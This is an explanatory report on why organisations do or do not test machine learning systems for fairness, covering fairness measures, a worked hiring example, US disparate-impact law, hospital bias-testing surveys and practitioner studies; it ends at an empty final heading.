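# Why companies do or do not test machine learning systems for fairness: stakeholder demand and organisational pressure

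## What is fairness testing, and who decides whether it is done?

Fairness testing means measuring whether a machine learning system's errors or outcomes differ between groups of people, usually defined by sex, race, age, disability or some mix of these. The system might rank job applicants, score borrowers or match faces to photographs. Fairness testing is also called fairness assessment, bias evaluation or disaggregated evaluation. The last name refers to breaking down an overall score by group, which matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. For example, a face-matching model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 97% of the time for a group that makes up nine-tenths of users, and 77% of the time for everyone else.

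Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, trace the idea to the late 1960s, when psychometricians began to ask whether educational tests were fair. Researchers in machine learning and software engineering took it up around 2008, and 89% of the papers on testing software for fairness date from 2019 or later. Chen and colleagues treat unfairness as a kind of software bug. Engineers state a fairness condition, run the system on a set of inputs, and check whether the results meet the condition. Unlike an error in an invoice total, unfairness can't be detected from a single result, such as one rejected applicant, so the tester has to compare results across groups and decide beforehand what the comparison should show.

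### The steps of a test

A fairness test begins with choosing which groups to compare and which measure to use. Neither choice is technical, and practitioners (the data scientists, engineers and product managers who build, test or manage these systems) often rely on their own experience. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave eleven practitioners data on Portuguese school pupils and asked for a model to direct tutoring to those who needed it. Nine treated sex as a sensitive trait, which they saw as an obvious starting point. One former teacher also worried about the parents' jobs, having seen how a parent's education can influence a teacher's view of a child.

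Fairness testing also needs demographic data, meaning records of people's sex, race, age and similar traits. Of the nine participants who picked out sex, seven removed or ignored such traits, reasoning that a model cannot discriminate by traits it is not given. That reasoning is weak because other columns in the data can stand in for the missing one. Deleting the traits also leaves the tester unable to sort the results by group. A team can keep sex out of the model's inputs and still hold it separately for testing, if somebody collected it. One participant, who worked in Sweden, said that datasets there seldom record race.

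Running a fairness test is usually the easy part, because a toolkit can do the calculations. A fairness toolkit is a software package that takes a model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and computes one or more fairness measures. The user still has to choose which measures to compute. Most toolkits also offer mitigation algorithms, which adjust the data, the training or the model's outputs to reduce a gap between groups. Deng and colleagues studied two open-source toolkits: IBM's AI Fairness 360, which has more than 70 measures and nine mitigation algorithms, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and now has a volunteer community.

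After that, somebody has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter and, if it is, act on it by gathering better data, retraining the model, moving the cut-off score, choosing another model, or withdrawing the system. The last step is monitoring, because the people affected by a system after its release may differ from those in the test data. Teams easily skip this step. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, and several admitted that they had not properly checked how their models would respond to big changes in the incoming data.

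### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a company, and a model decides who goes forward. The company also knows which applicants were in fact qualified.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, of all applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Selected, of the qualified | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
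| Selected, of the unqualified | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30 of 700 (4.3%) | 0.43 |

The 0.70 in the top row is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The US benchmark for this ratio in employment is the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024), and the model's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold.

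Now take only the qualified applicants. A qualified man has a 60% chance of selection and so does a qualified woman, so on this measure there is no gap at all. Chen and colleagues give the standard names. *Statistical parity* requires that the probability of selection be the same for each group:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

*Equal opportunity* requires the same thing among the qualified only:

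P(selected | woman, qualified) = P(selected | man, qualified)

The model fails statistical parity and passes equal opportunity, and both results are calculated correctly. Among the applicants, 40% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified, so even a model that selected all 700 qualified people and nobody else would have an impact ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths mark.

Equal opportunity takes qualifications into account, but that does not necessarily make it the better measure, because it depends on how someone decided who was qualified. If that label comes from the ratings of past managers who underrated women, the label is wrong and the 60% figure based on it carries the same error. Equal opportunity also misses the gap in the bottom row of the table, where an unqualified man is more than twice as likely to get through as an unqualified woman, so the model's mistakes favour men.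 A stricter condition called *equalized odds* would catch this, because it requires selection rates to match among the unqualified as well as the qualified.

The company still has to choose if it tries to pass both tests. To reach a ratio of 0.80 with the same 300 men, it must select 240 women, 30 more than before. If the extra 30 are qualified, 70% of qualified women get through against 60% of qualified men, and the system no longer meets equal opportunity. If they are unqualified, it still does, but the company has sent forward 30 people it believes cannot do the job. The company could also select fewer men. Someone with the authority to do so must decide whom to hire and which drawbacks to accept.

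In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance for employers on hiring algorithms, the EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", useful for drawing a first inference and prompting a closer look. The ratio can be unstable when numbers are small. If an employer considers ten men and ten women and picks three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one more woman would raise it to 1.00. Under the guidelines, a large difference may therefore not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the rule, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. The nine-point gap in the worked example is also far too wide to be due to chance. For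 these reasons, courts often prefer a test of statistical significance. Pandya (2026), in *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination*, observes that the agencies made the rule simple on purpose, and that many critics think this makes it less accurate.

A company can test the model alone or the whole hiring process, since the model is often one stage among several, followed by interviews and reference checks. Under the guidelines, federal agencies look first at the whole process, from application to hire. If the final result shows no adverse impact, they will not usually expect the employer to examine each stage. A company could therefore have a screening model with an impact ratio of 0.70, later stages that offset it, and little reason to worry that the agencies will object to the model.

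### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law separates two kinds of discrimination, and the difference affects what a company can do with a test result. *Disparate treatment* means basing a decision about someone on a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, a hiring model might subtract points for being a woman. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. A model can have a disparate impact on women even if it never sees an applicant's sex.

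The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful anyway. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, describes the three steps of a case today. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing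 can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio of 0.70 therefore raises the question of discrimination but does not settle it. The company in the example might defend its model by showing that the scores predict performance at work. It would then have to consider whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Machine learning differs here from a traditional aptitude test, because building one model tends to produce many others that perform about as well. The EEOC warned in 2023 that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development.

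Closing a gap between groups' results also carries a legal risk. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a claim.

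Disparate-impact doctrine is now in dispute. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into race-based decisions. It also concluded that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that month that a disparate-impact case was also on its way to the Supreme Court. Rescinding the guidelines would not by itself remove the liability. Disparate impact would remain in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use it, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*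 (2026) points out.

### Who holds each decision

In a typical company, different people make these choices. The practitioner can run the test. De Souza Santos and colleagues started by interviewing software testers, but had to widen their search because data scientists and programmers were doing most of the fairness testing. Designers were checking interfaces for bias, and the dedicated testers had little part in it. So the people who build the model also tend to be the ones who test it for fairness.

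A manager, who is also responsible for the delivery date, decides whether data scientists have time to test for fairness. A data scientist can compute an impact ratio in an afternoon if the demographic data is available. Obtaining the data, finding out why the ratio is, say, 0.70, and training a replacement model can take weeks, so that work requires a budget request.

Legal staff judge the risk. They consider whether the company could defend the model as job-related, whether a proposed fix might amount to disparate treatment, and what would happen if the test results came up in a lawsuit. National Law Review advises employers to route such analysis through their lawyers so that attorney-client privilege can protect it. Practitioners seem to expect lawyers to be involved. When Deng and colleagues asked in a survey which experts respondents would bring in on a fairness issue, 21 of the 27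 who answered chose legal and regulatory experts, 20 chose experts in the business domain, and 14 chose experts in reputational risk. The sample is tiny and came partly from online communities devoted to machine learning fairness. The question was also about whom people would consult, which is not quite the same as who makes the final decision.

The head of the business or product usually decides whether to release a system. In the hiring example, that person must choose between launching at 0.70, paying for a delay, and changing whom the company selects. These leaders rarely read code. A data scientist in financial services told Deng and colleagues that leaders would need a simple format and compelling visualisations before they adopted a toolkit.

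People outside the company may ask for test results. Many employers buy their hiring software from a vendor, which makes the employer the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, a deployer could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured the deployer that it was safe. The agency suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had checked selection rates, and whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on statistical significance. Investors may ask for results too, and one respondent to the survey wanted toolkits to produce scorecards for these outside audiences. Regulators have more power to demand answers, but some use it more often than others. The EEOC takes up complaints from individuals, and rejected applicants seldom know how anyone else fared, whereas bank examiners can inspect a lender even if nobody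 has complained.

Any of these people can prompt a test, and several of those inside the company can prevent one by not setting aside time or resources for it. Only the practitioner needs the software. It is free to download, so its price does not explain why some companies don't use it.

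## How common is fairness testing, and which organisations do it?

The best figures on fairness testing come from hospitals in the United States, which are asked about it every year in a large national survey. In 2024, 74% of the hospitals that used predictive models said they had tested at least some of them for bias, and 57% said they had tested all or most. There is no comparable figure for companies in general. In surveys of large firms, executives are mostly asked about risks and policies. Interview studies describe how practitioners at particular companies test for fairness, but they don't measure how many companies do so.

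### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, sends hospitals a federally funded questionnaire on information technology every year. In 2023 the association began asking about machine learning and other predictive models. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis, a fall or readmission. If a model underestimates the risk for one group, patients in that group may miss care that others get.

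Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises the results for the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Testing on local data is important because a model that works well for one hospital's patients may work badly for another's.

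The federal report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure for the same year, with 73% of hospitals testing for bias. The two figures are compatible because the 73% includes every hospital that had tested any of its models. Hospitals could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models, or that they did not know.

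| Hospitals using predictive models that tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few models | 29% | 17% |
| Any models | 73% | 74% |

Nong's 44% matches the top row, so that study evidently left out hospitals that had tested only some or few of their models. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same surveys separately and found that 45% of hospitals had tested all or most models in 2023 and 56.9% in 2024. The stricter count is probably more useful for patients, because a hospital that has tested only one of its ten models still counts towards the 73%.

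In the table, the share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed, while the share testing all or most of their models rose by 13 percentage points and the share testing only some or few fell by 12. Hospitals that already tested some of their models seem to have begun testing more of them, and few hospitals seem to have started testing for the first time. This is only an inference, because a somewhat different set of hospitals replied each year.

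Hospitals remain less likely to test for bias than for accuracy. In 2024, 71% of hospitals that used models reported testing all or most of them for accuracy, and at least 14% reported doing this for accuracy but not for bias. Those hospitals already had the predictions and the true outcomes, and hospitals routinely record patients' age and sex, so a lack of software or data seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Small numbers of patients may have deterred some of them from testing for bias.

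### How far to trust the hospital figures

In 2024, 21% of respondents said they did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for bias. Chang and colleagues appear to have kept these hospitals in the total, which leaves about 5% that said they had tested none. If some of these hospitals with unknown status had tested, the true share that had tested would be above 74%.

Non-response, by contrast, probably makes testing look more common than it is. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not reply were smaller, more often rural and less often part of a larger system. Both research teams corrected for this by giving more weight to respondents that resembled the missing hospitals. This works if small rural hospitals that did not reply behave like those that did, but not if hospitals failed to reply because they had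 few technical staff, since those hospitals may also test less. As a rough illustration, if the missing hospitals used models as often as the others but were half as likely to have tested all or most of them, the national figure for 2024 would be about 43% instead of 57%.

The answers are also self-reported. The association asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. That person may know that a committee approved a model but not what the committee checked. In 2024, 97% of hospitals could name someone accountable for evaluating models, and 66% had a dedicated committee or task force, yet a fifth could not say whether anyone had tested for bias. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, which is a little odd because hospitals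 also reported more thorough testing in 2024.

The question is also broad. Its example of bias testing is "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". False positive parity means the model wrongly flags healthy people at the same rate in each group, which is one half of the equalized odds condition. Because "conditions" and "other factors" count, a hospital could answer yes after comparing patients with and without diabetes, without looking at race or sex. The question does not cover how large any gap was or whether the hospital acted on it.

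A single test can also count many times, because the question allows data from "your hospital or health system". If a company with 30 hospitals tested a model once on pooled data, all 30 could truthfully report a test. Patients at each hospital would still benefit if the model behaved similarly everywhere, but the pooled result could hide a problem at a hospital whose patients differed from the rest.

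More recent data should eventually show whether hospitals also test newer tools. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) kept the question about predictive models and added one about generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and discharge summaries. Using the responses, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals were using generative AI in 2025. They analysed which hospitals use AI and who built it, but not bias testing.

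### Which hospitals test more

Chang and colleagues break the results down by type of hospital. The figures below are shares of hospitals that use predictive models. They appear to be based on the stricter count, since they average about 44% and 57%.

| Type of hospital | Tested for bias, 2023 | Tested for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
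| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| 400 beds or more | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 41% | 52% |
| Uses the leading vendor of health records software | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 42% | 45% |

Hospitals differed most by whether they belonged to a larger system. The share of system members testing their models rose by 16 points between the two years, while the share of independent hospitals doing so hardly changed. Testing also became much more common among customers of Epic, the leading records vendor, than among other hospitals. The survey cannot show whether Epic made testing easier or its customers were the hospitals best placed to expand their testing anyway.

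According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test their models for accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, belonged to a hospital system or had developed their own models. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were the most likely to test locally, ahead of those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suggested that hospitals may see outpatient and billing models as less risky, although a biased outpatient model can also deny people care.

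The surveys show that wealthier hospitals are more likely to test their models, but not that money is the reason. That explanation is plausible, because testing takes staff time and a hospital with a surplus can pay for it. Nong argues that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients, and that policymakers should help these hospitals gain the capacity to evaluate what they buy.

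The traits linked to testing are also linked to each other. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive models in 2025, system members were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to build some of their own models. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margins were 15 points more likely to do so than the rest. Both gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for size, ownership, location and several other traits. A rich hospital that tests its models is therefore quite likely to belong to a system and build some of its own models, and any of these three traits could be the reason it tests.

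Statistical adjustment can separate the effects of only those traits that the survey records. A hospital with a strong data science team may build its own models and test them because the team knows how, whatever the hospital's margin. Well-run hospitals may both earn more and check their software more carefully. A hospital might also build its own model because its managers distrust a vendor's product, and the same distrust would lead them to test. To show that money itself leads hospitals to test, researchers would need something like grants awarded to hospitals by lottery.

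Differences in resources do not explain the breakdown by hospital type very well either. In 2023 the largest hospitals were only 4 points ahead of the smallest, and the gap was not statistically significant. For-profit hospitals were far ahead of all others in both years, at more than 80%. The 2024 sample included only 222 of them, and if a few chains own most of them, a few decisions at headquarters could explain the figure.

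### Companies outside health care

The largest survey of companies more broadly is *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture. In February and March 2024, it surveyed 1,000 organisations around the world with annual revenue of at least $500 million that were using or developing AI, or planned to. The respondents were senior executives with some knowledge of how their company made decisions about responsible AI, a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

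Only 29% of these executives named discrimination or unfairness as a risk relevant to their company's AI, compared with 51% for privacy and data governance, 47% for cybersecurity and 45% for reliability. Companies that don't see unfairness as a relevant risk have little reason to test for it.

The questionnaire also included an item close to fairness testing, "assessment of performance across different demographic groups". Answers ranged from "not applied" to "fully operationalized", meaning that the company required it for all relevant models. The paper does not report the results. They would be hard to generalise anyway, because Reuel and colleagues asked about fairness measures only where the executive had already named fairness as a risk. That left around 290 companies, presumably the ones most likely to test.

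The paper reports two overall scores out of 100. The organisational score covers policies, training, leadership and processes, and 9% of companies reached its top level. The operational score covers the concrete measures companies take against the risks they have named, including fairness, and only 0.8% reached its top level. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan more than they carry out.

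That is probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Companies could earn 25, 50 or 75 points for intermediate answers to the organisational questions. They earned 100 points on the operational questions for a measure that was fully in place, but nothing for one they were still rolling out. A company that was halfway through putting everything in place would score about 50 on the organisational scale and zero on the operational one.

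Companies that named fairness as a risk scored only about 3 points higher on the operational scale than those that didn't, after accounting for the other risks they named. The paper also reports that companies more exposed to AI regulation scored lower, but this result is hard to interpret. The questionnaire numbers its answers from 1, for companies already subject to regulation, to 4 for those expecting none and 5 for those unsure. If the researchers kept that numbering in their analysis, the negative relationship they found would instead mean that companies further from regulation scored lower.

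The executives may also have described their companies too favourably. Reuel and colleagues warn that people tend to give socially desirable answers and that those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Senior executives are a risky choice of respondent on this subject because they know what policy the company has adopted, but a data scientist under deadline is more likely to know whether anyone followed it. The sample also leaves out smaller firms, so the results don't cover a company with 50 employees and one data scientist.

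According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. This does not show that testing increased, because a policy may commit a company to fairness without requiring anyone to compare results across groups. The report also states that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist.

### From improvised tests to procedures

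Interviews with practitioners give a better idea of how testing has changed. The usual starting point is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), one of the first studies of what commercial teams did about fairness and what they needed. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that teams tended to react after someone outside had reported a problem and seldom looked for disparities beforehand.

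Holstein also co-wrote the broadest review of this literature, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only studies that gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops.

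The early studies in the review describe little fairness testing, and many participants had never done any. A public incident or a motivated individual had usually prompted the tests that did happen. Some developers came across biases "by happenstance", and some informal checks grew out of conversations at the water cooler. Some practitioners said their employers had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful biases.

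Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures for fairness testing. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that many practitioners who specialise in fairness had built dedicated testing processes. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employer helped them learn to use fairness toolkits. Teams in several studies considered bias at the start of a project, when they were still deciding what the model should predict. Some also brought in user researchers to find harms that quantitative tests might not detect.

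Deng and colleagues describe this shift as incomplete. A few of the studies look at finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. They found organisations that listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. An executive at such an organisation could honestly answer in a survey that the organisation requires testing.

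The trend is probably real, since many separate research teams have described it, but the review does not establish how large it is. It shows that more studies now find established procedures, which may partly reflect a change in whom researchers interview. Few companies had fairness specialists in 2019, so researchers at first interviewed mostly ordinary developers. Later studies that recruit specialists will tend to find companies with procedures, because a company that employs a fairness specialist has usually decided to do something about fairness.

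One study cited in the review, Vaast (2025), avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence of change than a comparison between different samples, but it concerns attitudes, not whether anyone ran a fairness test.

The studies also cover a narrow part of the world. Deng and colleagues report that only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia. They give inconsistent figures for the share with participants from the United States, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. People who volunteer for an interview about fairness are also likely to care about it more than their colleagues do. Only three of the studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people while they work, so nearly all of this evidence,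 like the hospital figures, relies on what people say they do.

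## What do practitioners say makes them test?

In one survey, 22 of 24 practitioners said that "stakeholder demand" was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Stakeholder demand means a request or expectation from anyone whose wishes matter to the team, such as a superior, customer, investor or regulator. This is the most direct evidence on why practitioners test, but the respondents were few and self-selected, and they answered one broad question. Larger surveys cover how much practitioners think fairness matters and which methods they use, but not what prompts them to test.

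### The survey

Deng and colleagues ran the survey for their 2022 study of fairness toolkits to supplement interviews in which they watched people use the toolkits. They emailed it to contacts, advertised it in online communities on Reddit, LinkedIn and Slack, and encouraged people to pass it on. The survey was anonymous and every question was optional.

Of the 71 people who started, 56 finished at least one of the three sections and 21 finished all three. Questions about the respondents' workplaces came last. Deng and colleagues suspect that some people left because they knew little about fairness, and others because they did not want to discuss their employer's culture.

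| Question | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Is stakeholder demand important in deciding whether to test? | Yes: 22 of 24 (92%) | 74–98% |
| Does your organisation have a defined process for fairness? | Yes: 5 of 31 (16%) | 7–33% |
| Would it provide enough time and resources to address a fairness concern? | Yes: 11 of 21 (52%) | 32–72% |
| Would you look for the fastest available solution? | Yes: 14 of 24 (58%) | 39–76% |

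When asked about a defined process, 15 of the 31 practitioners said their organisation had none and 11 were not sure. Practitioners are unlikely to test because of a process they have never heard of, so in most of these workplaces a test probably depended on somebody asking for it or on the practitioner's own initiative.

Deng and colleagues' figures on time and resources are inconsistent. They report 24 respondents, but count only 11 who said yes and 10 who said no. Their percentages fit a total of 21, which the table uses. If three more people did answer, between 11 and 14 of the 24 said yes, which is still a fairly even split.

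In their comments, one respondent described acting on concerns "raised by superiors", and another wrote that, if there were a significant fairness issue, "we would request more time and budget from the stakeholders". Deng and colleagues present both comments as signs of external pressure, but only the first describes demand. In the second, the practitioner would already know about the problem and would be asking stakeholders for the time and money to work on it.

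Of the 39 people who gave reasons for exploring a toolkit, 32 chose learning more about fairness concepts and terminology. Curiosity may therefore be enough to make someone open a toolkit, even if people usually test systems at work only when asked.

### How much can 22 of 24 show?

The intervals in the table show how much uncertainty comes from the small number of answers. They use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when samples are small or the result is close to 0% or 100%. If a share *p* of *n* people give an answer, the two limits are:

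(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 22 of 24 people, the limits are 74% and 98%. The textbook formula would give 81% and 103%, but a share can't exceed 100%. If the 24 people had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be as low as three-quarters, which is still a large majority.

The respondents were not a random sample, and 47 of the 71 people who started the survey did not answer the question about stakeholder demand. The share calling it important would fall to 31% if all 47 had called it unimportant, and rise to 97% if they had all called it important. Neither extreme is likely, but this range is much wider than the Wilson interval, and it still leaves out everyone who never opened the survey link.

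This selection could have pushed the result either way. Members of online fairness communities may test out of conviction and care less than most practitioners about whether anyone asks them to. But people whose employers never discuss fairness would have had little demand to report, and they may have been the first to give up on the survey.

Another problem is that respondents rated several factors, but Deng and colleagues report the result only for stakeholder demand. If 23 of the 24 also considered legal risk important, demand would not stand out. Respondents could also call as many factors important as they liked, so their answers do not show which one they would put first.

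The word "stakeholder" also covers people with different kinds of influence. The result would have been the same whether all 22 were thinking of their managers or half were thinking of managers and half of customers. The respondent who would ask stakeholders for a bigger budget presumably meant people inside the company, while another used the word for customers and investors. Anyone who wants more testing needs to know which group matters, because a company could change what it rewards managers for, while customers would first have to know that they can ask for a test.

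Habiba and colleagues interviewed practitioners in Germany about explainability (making a model's outputs understandable to people), according to the 2026 review of industry studies by Deng and colleagues. The practitioners traced their employers' requirements to regulation, demands from clients and the business, risk management, and internal ethics policies. A survey on fairness testing could offer respondents a similar list to separate these sources of pressure.

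Even a precise answer would not show that demand changes what people do. A practitioner who tests every model out of conviction and one who has never tested anything might both call stakeholder demand important, the first because a request makes it easier to get time for the work, and the second because a request seems most likely to change that. To measure the effect of demand, researchers would have to compare how often people test when someone asks and when nobody does. Deng and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

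Like the executives surveyed by Reuel and colleagues, practitioners may give answers that make them look good. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, warns that its participants may have overstated their knowledge or use of fairness practices. The wish to look good probably did not inflate the 92%, since testing at a stakeholder's request sounds less admirable than testing on principle.

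### Larger surveys

*Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 117 professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers discarded 80 of the 197 submissions they received in May and June 2023, including 32 from people who had never worked on a project where fairness was critical and ten with answers that a language model had probably written.

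Respondents compared fairness with six other qualities, including accuracy, security and usability, in the fields they knew best. In most comparisons, the most common answer was that fairness ranked below the other quality. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that practitioners still treat fairness as "second-class".

The same people sounded more committed when they did not have to choose. More than three-quarters thought it worthwhile to deal with fairness at each stage of building and running a model. This is a reason for caution about the 22 of 24, who also did not have to choose and might have ranked stakeholder demand lower against a deadline or the availability of data.

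Fairness ranked higher in law, where the most common answer placed it above accuracy. It ranked low in finance, where regulators are also active, so legal pressure may not explain the result in law. Only 17 people answered for law, politics, economics and finance combined, so neither result is reliable.

Ferrara and colleagues asked which roles a team needs to manage fairness at each stage. For monitoring a model's performance and quality, 81 of the 117 respondents chose managers, more than chose any other role. But the survey did not ask who requests fairness tests, so it does not show whether managers do. One respondent described stakeholders as a possible obstacle, saying that whether a team could use a certain type of fairness measure depended partly on "the priorities of the stakeholders".

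Other surveys differ on how highly practitioners rank fairness. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers four that compared fairness with other goals of responsible AI. Practitioners ranked it among the higher priorities in two and among the lower ones in the other two. They ranked privacy first in all four, which the reviewers attribute to privacy laws. This is consistent with outside pressure raising an issue's priority, although practitioners may also care about privacy because they use these systems themselves.

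Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, surveyed practitioners about 28 practices for making models fairer and collected 155 valid responses. They split the practices among three questionnaires to save time, so only 47 to 56 people rated each practice. Respondents scored the practices for their effect on fairness, how often they are applied, and the effort they take.

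Practitioners who answered Voria and colleagues' questionnaire thought all 28 practices helped. They reported using data preparation practices most often, such as balancing the number of people from each group. They also rated generating sets of fairness tests well for its effect. Their opinions of the effort it takes ranged from low to high, and they reported only average use. This suggests that practitioners do not adopt a practice simply because they believe it works. Voria and colleagues suggest that a lack of resources, awareness or organisational support may hold back testing. This interpretation is plausible, but the questionnaire did not ask for reasons.

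The answers about frequency may not be very accurate either. The researchers wanted to know how often practitioners adopt a practice "or are willing to adopt" it, so the answers may mix actual use with willingness. Only about 4% of the answers on frequency were "I have no idea", which is surprisingly low because respondents did not need any experience with fairness and some of the practices were highly specialised. Some respondents may have been guessing.

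### Evidence that demand matters less

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of demand, and it found almost none. It surveyed 181 practitioners on Prolific about fairness toolkits, using a standard theory of why people adopt technology. One factor in the theory is social influence, the belief that people who matter to you, such as colleagues and supervisors, think you should use the tool. Another is facilitating conditions, the necessary support and resources that the organisation provides.

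The researchers estimated how well each factor predicted people's intention to use a toolkit, with the other factors held constant. Expected usefulness was the strongest predictor. A practitioner who scored one standard deviation higher on it would score 0.465 standard deviations higher on intention. Habit came next, at 0.323 standard deviations.

The coefficient for social influence was 0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.862). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, is about −0.12 to 0.14. Social influence could therefore have a small effect on intention in this model, though a much smaller one than expected usefulness has. Organisational support did not significantly predict either intention or use. Voria and colleagues infer that practitioners adopt toolkits largely on their own initiative.

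That seems to contradict the 22 of 24, but demand may work through expected usefulness. A toolkit is more useful to someone whose employer expects a fair system, as Voria and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce that factor. Holding expected usefulness constant would then hide much of the effect of demand. Their model also let social influence affect use only through intention, so it could fail to account for practitioners who didn't want to use a toolkit but did so on a manager's orders.

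Voria and colleagues asked whether respondents' companies required them to use toolkits, which would measure demand more directly, but their paper does not include the answers. Teams can also test without a toolkit, for example by calculating an impact ratio in a spreadsheet, so toolkit use is an incomplete measure of testing. Habit was the strongest predictor of actual use, but some practitioners may have started using toolkits because a manager told them to.

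Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that bias testing was typically informal and started by interested individuals rather than required by the business. Limited time and resources also contributed to the lack of systematic testing. Some people evidently test out of personal interest, without being asked, so demand is not strictly necessary. The interviews are still compatible with the answers to Deng and colleagues' survey, because if nobody asks for tests, only people who care a good deal about fairness will run them, and many systems will go untested.

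### What the surveys did not ask

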